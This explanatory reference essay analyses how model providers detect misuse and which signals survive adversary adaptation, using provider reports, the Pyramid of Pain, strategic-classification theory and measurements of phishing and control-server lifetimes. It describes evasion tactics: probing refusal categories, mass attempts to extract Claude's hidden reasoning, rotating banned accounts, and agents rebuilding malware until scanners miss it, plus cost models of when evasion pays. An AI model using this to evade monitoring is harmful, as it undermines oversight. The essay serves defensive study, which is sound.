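# Which signals of AI misuse stay useful as adversaries adapt

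## What a model provider can see, and why detection is hard

Large language models are programs that write text and computer code and, once a developer connects them to other software, carry out tasks such as searching a database or running commands. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable models on their own computers and sell access. Most customers do ordinary work with the models, but some run scams, break into networks, post propaganda under false names or copy a model's abilities in bulk. The companies employ investigators and build automated detectors to find these customers. People who lose an account this way often come back, and they tend to change their methods when they do.

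The raw material of detection is the signal: anything a provider can observe that makes misuse more or less likely, such as an odd payment card or a thousand accounts that all start work in the same minute. Adaptation is a change an adversary makes in order to avoid detection or to recover from a ban. Decay is the loss, over time, of a signal's power to separate misuse from ordinary use. Signals decay at very different speeds, largely because they differ in the cost of change, meaning the money, time and lost effect an adversary bears to stop producing them. (Security analysts often draw this as a ranking, the Pyramid of Pain, which runs from the traces an attacker replaces most easily to the ones that hurt most to give up.)

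### What a provider records

People use a model through a chat website or app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. To use the API, a developer opens an account, adds a payment method and receives a secret key that identifies the account on every request. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main request type, lists what a request can contain: the conversation so far, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, such as a role for the model to play) and descriptions of any tools. A tool is a function that the model can request. For example, the model may request a share price, and the developer's program then looks it up and sends the result back in the next message. Each reply includes a count of the tokens, or word fragments, that the model processed and the reason the model stopped.

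When an intruder uses a model to attack a network, the provider can see the commands the model proposed and any output the intruder's program sent back, but not the machine at the other end.

Providers keep some of this on file. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and the verdicts of its automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), for up to 30 days by default, though under some customers' terms it keeps no content. It treats account details, billing and usage statistics as a separate class of data. For users of its consumer products, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information, device and browser details, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and the dates and times of access. A provider can get timing and volume from records like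 these with almost no extra work, since every request has a time and a size.

None of what a provider sees establishes who is typing. A developer's product may have a million users but appear to the provider as one customer. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable scrambled code for each end user, to every request. Abusers exploit this gap by sharing one account among many users or by running many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of investigations, describes an account that turned out to be a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the company's model, Claude, in a matter of days. Other operators in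 the report each held thousands of accounts. Any detector that adds up a user's behaviour over time needs a stable identity for that user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its own defence has this limitation, but notes that creating and rotating accounts may also leave anomalies.

A provider also sees only part of an adversary's activity, and no identifier would fix that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and sometimes involves more than one company's models.

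### One operation, described three ways

A case in Anthropic's report shows how differently the same misuse can be described. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and had Claude play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people across about 2.36 million messages. The studio also used gig workers, roughly one for every three personas, to handle live video calls and anything else that might reveal the other personas were AI.

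The operation produced several signals that each raised the odds of misuse somewhat, but an innocent customer could have produced any of them. Requests came through proxy services, which hide where traffic starts. Resellers in China use the same kind of service to get around Anthropic's regional limits. The system prompt contained instructions for each persona never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for a video call. The operation also sent a large volume of requests.

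A signature is a narrower rule that matches a fixed trace, such as an exact string or a known address. Anthropic published several indicators (specific recorded traces of an attacker) from the case, including a few web domains, the names of two app packages and the address of one proxy in the United States. A rule that flags any account connecting from that proxy's address is a signature. It is easy to run and probably raises few false alarms while the studio holds that address, but it becomes useless once the studio rents another.

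A behavioural pattern is a regularity in what a user does over time, regardless of the words, accounts or addresses they use. The pattern here was thousands of characters running in parallel, each leading a different person through the same fixed sequence of conversational stages, with an average of about 500 messages per character over two weeks. Switching to new domains and accounts would not change this pattern, and the studio would have to run a different scam to remove it.

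Behaviour is harder to change than an address, but it is also harder to tell apart from legitimate business, so watching it cannot fully replace signatures. An honest companion app, whose users know they are talking to software, could produce much the same pattern as this one. The advertising made this one a fraud, and Anthropic found that the deception and the money-making were "not visible from inside any exchange".

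### From detection to disruption

That is why a flag usually starts an inquiry. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the process. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they learned. Since nobody can read all the traffic, the team also uses software that summarises and groups conversations. In an earlier report, Anthropic credited two such methods, Clio and hierarchical summarisation, with helping to find patterns of misuse in large volumes of conversations.

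OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a cluster of accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that mask a user's location) and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A legitimate user, such as a language teacher, might do all of that. The case became much stronger when investigators found the resulting comments and images on the social network X, posted by accounts that looked fake. They also read a work report that the operators had uploaded to ChatGPT, which described how to set up social media accounts that would escape detection. OpenAI still described its attribution only as "likely", and it could not establish which institution the operators of a related cluster belonged to.

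Any action a provider takes on a detection may teach the adversary something. Blocking a single request reveals the most, because the adversary sees the result immediately and can easily try again. The sample reply in Anthropic's API documentation has a field for the category of the refusal ("cyber", in the example), and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page describes an error code specific to its cyber policy. Honest developers need this information to fix their products, but an adversary can use it to test ways of avoiding detection. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and then built a larger campaign from the few techniques that worked.

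OpenAI's developer documentation describes graded responses. The company may delay an answer while it runs further checks, which a user could mistake for a slow connection. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it loses access to the model. Where the developer supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI can cut off one end user without affecting the others.

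Requiring identification is a step between a warning and a ban. Anthropic can require it when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. According to its *Identity verification on Claude* page, users must show a physical government photo ID and possibly take a live selfie, and businesses must also give a registration number. An adversary learns that the account is under suspicion, but not why, and has to abandon it or use up an identity trying to keep it. A legitimate user flagged by mistake can keep the account by passing the check, though doing so is somewhat annoying.

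A ban also doesn't reveal what triggered it, but someone with many accounts can look for the reason by comparing the banned accounts with the rest. Some operators can simply switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool, which suggests that the operators had planned for the loss. Anthropic also shut down a covert platform that served life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access, and the operator was back within days.

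A provider that investigates quietly learns more without revealing anything to the adversary, but the harm continues in the meantime. Sharing findings privately with other companies also reveals little. But publishing them carries more risk, and *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) warns that public discussion of detection signals could help attackers design queries that evade detection. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published domains, an address and an outline of how the apps had evaded store review. It also gave platform-specific indicators, such as the identities of the apps' publishers in the stores, directly to Apple and Google.

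### How an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and its detector has a false negative rate (the share of real misuse it misses) of 10% and a false positive rate (the share of legitimate users it wrongly flags) of 1%. The detector flags 900 abusive accounts, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

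| False positive rate | Abusers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Catching more abusers barely helps, since even a detector that missed none would reach a precision of only 9% at the same 1% false positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. When the target is rare, the false alarm rate limits the system. The later journal version adds that the required rate may be unattainably low.

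Better detectors have not solved this problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it works. It caught 93.1% of harmful segments of agents' work, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. If a detector had those rates per account in the example above, it would flag 931 abusers and about 50,000 others, so under 2% of flagged accounts would belong to abusers. The comparison is rough, since a segment is not an account and an operator could choose a stricter threshold and catch less misuse. But it suggests that a monitor at this setting works as a first filter and needs another check after it.

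The usual remedy is a second check. If the 10,890 flagged accounts go through another detector with the same error rates, 810 abusers and about 100 other users remain flagged, for a precision of 89%. However, the number of missed abusers rises from 100 to 190. The improvement in precision also depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same suspicious phrase, the second check won't clear the innocent people who used it.

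Providers don't publish enough for outsiders to work out their real error rates. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, up from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) gave for the previous six months, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. That is about one reversal for every 850 bans, but it doesn't imply a precision of 99.9%, because some people wrongly banned will open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing. The false negative rate is even harder to determine, including for providers, because they can measure it only on misuse that somebody has already found or staged.

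### Two ways a signal can fail

A signal can stop working because adversaries no longer produce it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Sometimes capable adversaries never produced the signal at all. Anthropic observes that in biology, openly stated malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, since careful users phrase their requests as ordinary research.

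A signal can also fail without adversaries changing their behavior, because other people start to produce it. Technical sophistication used to help investigators guess who was behind a cyberattack, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable for that purpose because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team. Legitimate users can weaken a signal too. OpenAI warns that its cyber safeguards may occasionally flag genuine security research, and ordinary traffic will look more like an attack as defenders hand more of their testing to AI agents.

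The two failures can cause the same drop in precision, the figure a provider is most likely to watch. The detector described earlier has a precision of 8%. If half of the abusers it used to catch change their habits, it flags 450 abusers and 9,990 others, and precision falls to 4.3%. If the abusers change nothing but twice as many legitimate users trip the rule, it flags 900 abusers and 19,980 others, and precision is again 4.3%. The first case calls for a new signal, and the second for a narrower rule or more context. The number of alerts distinguishes the two cases, but adaptation is harder to notice. Alerts nearly double when legitimate users are the cause. When adversaries have adapted, alerts drop by about 4%, which could be mistaken for normal variation, while the number of abusive accounts that go unflagged rises from 100 to 550.

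## Why some signals cost more to change than others

An adversary who has lost an account has to decide what to change before trying again, and some changes are much easier than others. Security analysts noticed this long before companies sold access to language models. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group often called Comment Crew. It included a long list of the group's domain names and technical details of more than 40 of its tools. David Bianco, who worked on intrusion detection, saw many defenders discussing the domains and few discussing the tools. In his blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), he argued that they were neglecting the more valuable information, and he ranked indicators by how much trouble losing them causes an attacker.

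### The Pyramid of Pain

File hashes are the easiest of these signals to change. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. IP addresses are the next easiest. An attacker who uses an anonymising service such as Tor may change address frequently without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

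The middle level holds artefacts, the traces that an attack leaves on a network or a machine. Bianco gives the example of a scanning tool that sends websites a program name with one space or semicolon out of place. If a defender blocks that name, the attacker must work out what gave the tool away and fix it, which takes some effort even if the fix is trivial. Losing a whole tool is worse, since the attacker must find or write another and learn to use it well. Bianco (2014), in a talk also titled *The Pyramid of Pain*, described a team of defenders who kept encountering the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily swap the part that handled network traffic. The team could detect the tool reliably once it realised that one distinctive function belonged to the part that never changed.

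Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning how an attacker works rather than the traces left behind, are at the top. One technique is to log in with a stolen password hash instead of the password. Many tools can do this, but a defender who spots the technique in a machine's logs doesn't need to know which tool the attacker used. Bianco calls TTPs the expression of an attacker's training. He thinks an attacker who has to keep retraining will start to wonder whether the target is worth the effort.

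Watching only behaviour, as the pyramid seems to recommend, is likely to produce more false alarms. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document from the body that sets the internet's technical standards, adds scales for fragility and precision to Bianco's pyramid. Indicators higher up are less fragile, so they survive longer, but they are also less precise. A file hash matches one file and produces practically no false positives. A tool's fingerprint may also match harmless software that uses the same code library. TTPs found through anomaly detection are more likely to produce false alarms, and handling them takes trained analysts. TTPs are also hard to discover. In January 2023 the threat-sharing community AlienVault held about 5.5 million file hashes and 27,000 malware families, but only 631 groups of attackers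 with their TTPs.

The trade-off is less tidy than the diagram shows. Cloud services, VPNs and shared connections now put many users behind one IP address and let an attacker switch addresses easily, so an address has become both less precise and easier to change. Magonia's *Maximizing the Value of Indicators of Compromise*, a practitioner's essay, calls IP addresses the low-level indicator most prone to false positives, though they sit near the end that is supposed to be precise. Paine and colleagues say that the exact relation between pain, fragility and precision needs research.

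A high-precision signal is of little use if it never appears again. Bianco's *Stop Using Hashes for Detection (and When You Should Use Them)* (2022) examined 11.3 million malicious files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal during 2021. About 92% of the files had only one submitter each, and only 0.33% had more than ten. If submitters roughly correspond to organisations, a hash that one company publishes will seldom catch anything at another.

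Fragile indicators are still worth keeping, because attackers who could change them often don't. Paine and colleagues describe how five IP addresses, seven domains, and a few hashes and email subject lines still gave defenders an effective tool against APT33, a group the security industry considers state-sponsored. Fragility also varies within a level. The hash of a phishing document may change sooner than the hash of a scanning tool that the attacker uses later and that never contacts the attacker's own servers. Magonia suggests treating most low-level indicators as context for another alert, which seems right for a provider too. A proxy address shared by thousands of people isn't enough to justify a ban, but it can help an investigator decide which of two suspicious accounts to read first.

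Defenders can sometimes get durability without so many false alarms. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), a project of the research organisation MITRE, recommends starting with a "spanning set", the observations that appear however an attacker carries out a technique. The defender then picks the observations most specific to malicious behaviour and adds exclusions for known innocent cases. The exclusions must depend on something an attacker can't easily alter, or the attacker will use them to avoid detection. A model provider, for example, would exempt a security firm because it passed a business check, not because it claims in a prompt to have permission to test a network.

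### A ladder for model providers

Model providers work with prompts and accounts more than file hashes, but they can rank these signals in the same way. The ladder below is this reference's own adaptation of Bianco's pyramid. Its order is based on reasoning about how hard each signal is for adversaries to change, not on measurement.

| Signal | What an adversary must do to change it | Who else produces it |
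|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Reword it | Almost nobody, unless the text is public |
| Account | Open or buy another | Nobody, unless people share the account or someone has stolen it |
| Payment card | Obtain another card that works | Very few people |
| Network route | Rent a different proxy or VPN | Other customers of the same service |
| Tooling | Replace or rewrite the software that sends the requests | Other users of that software |
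| Workflow | Reorganise the steps of the operation | Legitimate businesses doing similar work |
| Goal | Give up this kind of misuse | Nobody innocent, but the provider has to infer it |

The order of some adjacent signals on the ladder depends on the operator and the platform. An operator who already pays for a rotating proxy service can change network route at no extra cost, but may find it harder to get a working payment card. Account prices also vary widely between platforms.

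The adversary's goal is the most durable signal, because an adversary who abandons it has stopped the misuse. It would also be the most precise if providers could observe it, but they can only infer it, as in the dating-app case. The workflow is usually the closest thing they can observe, and relying on it leads to false alarms.

### When a change pays

A simple model, also constructed for this report, makes cost more exact. Let v be the daily value of an undetected operation, and d the share of that value the adversary loses once the provider recognises a signal. Let c be the cost of changing the signal, and L the number of days the provider needs to learn its new form.

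An adversary who changes nothing keeps v(1 − d) a day. One who pays c and changes the signal earns the full v for L days, which averages v − c/L a day. The second amount is larger when

v·d·L > c.

If an operation is worth $200 a day but loses 90% of that value when detected, and the provider needs a week to catch up after a change, then changing the signal gains the adversary $200 × 0.9 × 7 = $1,260. If the signal is an account and a new one costs $10, the gain is 126 times the cost. If the signal is a workflow that costs $5,000 to replace, the change costs more than it gains, and the adversary must either continue at $20 a day or quit.

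Suppose the provider works twice as fast, so that L falls to 3.5 days. The gain halves to $630, but the adversary still replaces the account and keeps the workflow. The extra speed only deters changes that cost between $630 and $1,260, which might include replacing a tool. To make a $10 account not worth replacing, the provider would have to recognise the new one within about 80 minutes. If the provider instead took four weeks, the gain would rise to $5,040, and even the workflow would be worth changing.

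Whether a change is worth paying for depends as much on the adversary as on the signal. At $800 a day, an operation facing the one-week provider would also gain $5,040, so it would replace its workflow. A spy agency may value its access at far more than that. Sharing also makes a change easier to justify, because a developer who sells the new workflow to 100 operations needs only $50 from each to recover the $5,000. However, the model assumes that the adversary knows which signal led to detection. An adversary who has to guess may pay for several changes before finding the right one.

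So far c is a single payment, but some changes also make the operation work less well every day afterwards. If a change destroys a share r of the daily value, the condition becomes

v·(d − r)·L > c.

If a scam can escape notice only by writing to a tenth as many victims, escaping costs it roughly 90% of its income, as much as detection does. d − r is then zero, so the change never pays, however little it costs to make and however slowly the provider learns. Signals of this kind should last longest, because neither cheaper tools nor more patience helps the adversary.

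### What the formal models prove

Computer scientists have studied this comparison of gain and cost for two decades. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost and the spammer gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that fools the filter, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain. For example, a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product.

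The test used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In one scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message. An ordinary filter, which weighted each word by how typical it was of spam, missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which calculated the spammer's best response in advance and adjusted for it, missed 93 and had no false positives. The second filter helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

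This recovery relied on generous assumptions. Each player knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the contest, it also didn't settle down. After spammers used a set of innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammers dropped those words, the words came to look innocent again, and the cycle restarted. If real adversaries behave like this, a signal that has decayed may recover after they abandon it, and a provider that deletes an old rule because it no longer fires may see the old behaviour return.

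*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) changed the order of play so that a "Jury" first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule may then alter what the Jury sees. Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2 to the Contestant, who therefore makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

Their main result concerns "separable" costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, each possible state has its own cost, and moving to a higher-cost state costs the difference. A household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 has to buy 50 more. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a rule whose accuracy, once people respond to it, is as close as desired to the best possible. The rule ignores whatever people can change at no cost.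 It sets a threshold on what is costly to change, and raises that threshold to allow for the cost people will bear to cross it. This is a mathematical version of Bianco's advice. The drawback is that honest people also have to clear the higher threshold.

Their experiment shows what ought to count as a cost. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Deleting a link or a phone number takes no skill, but it ruins the advertisement, so they treated it as costly. Changing the number of words loses the spammer nothing, so they treated it as cheap. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. That matters in practice, since no provider knows an adversary's costs exactly. (Hardt and colleagues admit that their own cost figures were rather arbitrary.)

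This positive result depends on the costs having a convenient structure. For general costs, the same work proves that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can find even a local optimum, a rule that small adjustments can't improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. A provider shouldn't expect to calculate the ideal detector, though it may still find a good one.

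Neither game shows which features will be hard to change. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) provides part of the answer by examining whether a feature causes the outcome being predicted. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source software, and applicants respond by contributing more. If the practice makes them better programmers, both the prediction and their actual skill change, which Miller and colleagues call improvement. If skilled programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra work is gaming, because it changes the prediction without changing the applicants' skill.

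Their paper isn't about security, but its distinction between gaming and improvement also applies there if "improvement" means less harm. Changing an IP address is gaming, because the address doesn't defraud anyone. Asking victims for money is part of what causes the fraud, so a scammer who evades the detector by no longer asking has also ended the scam. In this sense, features that cause the harm resist gaming. However, Miller and colleagues do not prove that such features are hard to change, and a scammer may find a different way to ask. The detector has to cover those alternatives too, which is the purpose of the spanning set that Adams and colleagues recommend.

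Features that don't cause harm can sometimes work too. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier uses only a symptom and still improves the outcome, because people find it easier to change the cause and the symptom together than to fake the symptom alone. Message volume might work this way, since the easiest way to send fewer messages is to pursue fewer victims, at least until the operator spreads the work over more accounts.

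They also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement can work out which way causation runs between features. Observational data alone can't generally settle that. A provider's old logs can therefore show that a signal accompanied misuse, but may not show whether it will stay useful once adversaries know about it. To judge that, investigators need to understand how the operation makes its money or reaches its victims.

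### Which costs AI lowers

Bianco assumed in his ranking that a person had to recompile the tool, register the domain or learn the new technique. AI agents can now do much of this. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. It also used AI workflows to research and register domains, configure servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

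A new detection used to give defenders time because adversaries had to rewrite their tool to evade it. Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says only that capable adversaries can "at least in theory" get past detections faster than defenders produce them. It warns specifically against relying only on static detections, which make up the lower levels of the pyramid.

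Signals at the higher levels may also become easier to change. TTPs were painful to change because people had to retrain, and a model already trained on many techniques removes some of that burden. Anthropic found that AI also helped extortion groups understand and adjust to unfamiliar systems. If AI cut the cost of the $5,000 workflow to $500, the adversary in the earlier example would replace it, since the $1,260 gain would exceed the cost. To prevent that, the provider would have to learn the new workflow in under three days, compared with just under four weeks before. This is a serious objection to the pyramid, and the past durability of behaviour doesn't answer it.

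Part of the answer is that defenders also have AI. In the model, the adversary's decision depends on c relative to L, so it stays the same if AI makes changing a signal ten times easier and learning the new form ten times faster. But c and L may not fall at the same rate. An adversary's agent can check in moments whether a rebuilt file passes a scanner, while a provider that writes a new behavioural rule also has to find out how many legitimate customers it flags.

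Some signals are harder to change than others mainly because AI lowers the one-off cost c much more than it reduces the lost effect r. An agent can rewrite a scam's messages with almost no effort, but the scam still has to persuade victims and collect their money. Some one-off costs, such as those of getting a bank account or passing an identity check, also depend on other people and institutions. AI may help with forgery, but it can't make the institution accept the result.

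GTG-20006 fits this division fairly well. Its files and servers were disposable, but it kept returning to Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and stole technology from companies that supply military drones. However often the agents rebuilt the malware, the group still needed to reach those victims and get the stolen data out. Anthropic could still connect the operation to Russian state espionage through its methods and choice of targets, and found the link consistent with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard.

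Rebuilding malware automatically also requires quick feedback. An attacker can test a file against a security product privately and as often as necessary. A provider's account-level detectors are harder to test, because the attacker has to risk losing accounts and a ban may come days after the behaviour that triggered it. The rebuilding is also a behavioural pattern, which Anthropic could see because the group used Claude to do it. If a group ran the same process with a model on its own computers, no provider would see it, and defenders would have to rely on evidence from the victims' side.

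## How fast addresses, domains and file hashes lose value

The ranking of signals by how hard they are to change rests mostly on reasoning, but researchers have measured how long the three kinds at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain last. These are internet addresses, domain names and file hashes, which are easier to study than most signals because outsiders can observe them. A researcher can visit a fraudulent website every half hour and record when it stops responding, but nobody outside a model provider can monitor an account this way. Most of the measurements come from phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) and from the servers that criminals use to control hacked machines.

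### Phishing sites

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) analysed 286,237 phishing URLs over five months. The URLs came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports from banks, security firms and internet providers. A program visited each page every 30 minutes and stopped after three consecutive failures. The median page lasted 5.46 hours after it entered the group's feed. The mean was 54 hours, because a minority of pages survived for days or weeks. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median life of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

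Blocklists often add pages like these too late. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, included only 18.41% of the URLs, and 83.93% of those pages had already gone offline when Google listed them. The paper's abstract applies the second figure to all the phishing sites, but the detailed results tie it to the ones Google listed. The averages also need some caution, because Lee and colleagues give a mean life of 55.89 hours for pages that Google listed and 35.96 hours for the rest, which would put the overall mean near 40 hours, not 54.

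An earlier study, *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), timed phishing attacks by their victims' visits. Phishing pages often load images from the website they imitate, so the real company's logs record people visiting the fake. *Sunrise to Sunset* used this method with a large financial company to track visits to 404,628 phishing URLs over a year. The average attack took 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after it began, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. Nearly 38% of victims' visits came after detection.

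The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months. The median page is therefore a poor guide to how useful an indicator can be. A blocklist entry for a typical page expires within hours, but an entry for a large campaign could protect thousands of people.

Lee and colleagues think attackers prolong a page's life by altering its appearance. Pages that changed more than 100 times had a median life of about 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for pages that changed once. The method creates some of this gap, because a program that checks a page every 30 minutes needs more than two days to record 100 changes. A page that disappeared within an afternoon could not have been counted in the first group, however often it changed.

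These measurements also leave out the time before a site was detected. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined about 1.5 million domains flagged on VirusTotal. Among those apparently registered by attackers, the median time from registration to first detection was 60 days, and a tenth took more than 403 days. Another 10.7% of the domains appeared to be legitimate sites that someone had broken into. A rule that blocks one of these sites also blocks its legitimate visitors, even after the owner has cleaned it up.

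### Servers that control hacked machines

An intruder who has taken over a machine usually needs a server to send it commands. *2025 State of the Internet* (2025), from Censys, which scans the whole internet, used one month of daily scans to measure how long these servers lasted for two attack toolkits. Cobalt Strike servers lasted a median of 5.0 days and a mean of 11.2, while Viper servers lasted a median of 18.5 and a mean of 17.4.

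Few Viper servers lasted close to the overall median of about 18 days, because most fell into two groups on either side of it. About 47% used one port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and had a median life of 5 days. Another 45% used a different port, and nearly all of those stayed online for the entire 30 days of scanning. A defender who deleted Viper addresses after 18 days would keep most of the first group far too long and drop most of the second too early.

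Censys also tested whether a trace inside the software would outlast the address. Copies of Cobalt Strike carry a watermark, a number that analysts believe corresponds to the buyer's licence. If an attacker moves the same copy to a new address, a defender who tracks the watermark can still follow it. Among servers with a watermark, the median life was 4 days when tracked by address and 6 days when tracked by watermark, which is a small gain. A watermark can also fail to identify a single attacker's copy, since some appeared on more than 100 machines, often because people were using cracked copies. The 30-day limit may hide part of the gain, because a watermark that lasted longer still counts as 30 days at most.

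Attackers replace their servers even faster when the hacked machines are household devices such as routers and cameras. For *Disposable Botnets* (2022), Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues set up decoy devices and collected 36 months of attacks between 2016 and 2021. About 70% of control servers were active for 5 days or less in the early periods, and about 90% were active for less than 5 days in the last period. File hashes also lost value quickly, since about 80% of the malware files in the first period circulated for less than 3 days.

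Most of these files contained a single fixed server address. When the server disappeared, the infected devices kept trying to contact it without success. Tanabe and colleagues ran 50 samples for up to a week and never saw an attacker move a device to a new server. Attackers apparently found it easier to infect devices again with a new file. Some of the turnover in addresses may still have been deliberate evasion, since the researchers suspect that attackers cycled through cloud providers' addresses to get around blocklists. But many attackers who reused the published code of Mirai, a well-known program for hijacking such devices, didn't even remove a dummy server address that its author had left there.

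A server that stops answering may answer again later. Davanian and Faloutsos (2022), in *MalNet*, contacted seven control servers six times a day for two weeks. After a server answered, it failed to answer the next attempt, four hours later, 91% of the time. No server answered all six attempts on any day. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 3.2% of phishing pages came back after three consecutive failures. A study that checks rarely, or stops checking soon after a failure, will underestimate some lifetimes.

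Addresses can also change without any decision by the attacker. The web page *churn monitor* charts how long devices infected with Mirai kept one address, using data from April to August 2024. A device stays infected after its address changes, but the old address may now belong to another customer of the same internet provider. A defender who blocks the old address misses the infected device and may block that customer instead.

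### Domains that last for years

By contrast, *Empirical Analysis of Lifespan Increase of IoT C&C Domains* (Uroz, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2024) concluded that the domains used to control malware on household devices were surviving much longer than earlier work had found. The study's 1,049 malware samples, from late 2022 and early 2023, contacted 549 domains. The control domains lasted 2.7 years on average, and seven that were still active averaged 5.7 years.

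These lifetimes come from registration records and historical DNS data, which show where a domain name has pointed over time. A domain can appear in those records without a working server behind it. One of the seven active domains pointed to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, for 60% of its lifetime, so it can't have controlled other machines during that time. The comparison with the past is also loose, because the earlier figures come from a 2015 study of ZeuS, a different kind of malware that infected Windows computers.

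Even so, the result is compatible with the short lifetimes that Tanabe and colleagues reported. Only 10% to 13% of their samples used a domain name, so their figures mainly describe addresses. An attacker who uses a domain can move the server and keep the name, which is a reason to expect the name to last longer.

Much of the spread in these results comes from what each team counted as being alive:

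| Source | What it timed | "Alive" means | Typical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Phishing pages | The page answers a program's visits | Median 5.46 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | Phishing attacks | Victims are still arriving | Mean 21 hours |
| Censys | Cobalt Strike servers | The server appears in daily scans | Median 5 days |
| Tanabe and colleagues | Control servers for household devices | Malware samples still contact the server | About 90% under 5 days (2020–21) |
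| Uroz and colleagues | Control domains for household devices | The domain appears in registration and DNS records | Mean 2.7 years |

### What happens when a study stops watching

A study can't measure the full life of a server that is still running when the study ends. Many of the Viper servers reached the 30-day limit of the Censys data, so their true lives could be 31 days or three years. The limit affects shorter records as well. A server that came online on the 20th of a 30-day month and was still running at the end would be recorded as lasting 11 days.

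A short window also exaggerates the share of long-lived servers. Suppose attackers start one 5-day server and one 100-day server every day. A 30-day scan would catch 34 of the 5-day servers and 129 of the 100-day servers, because many more of the 100-day servers were already running when the scan began. The window also makes individual lives look too short, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

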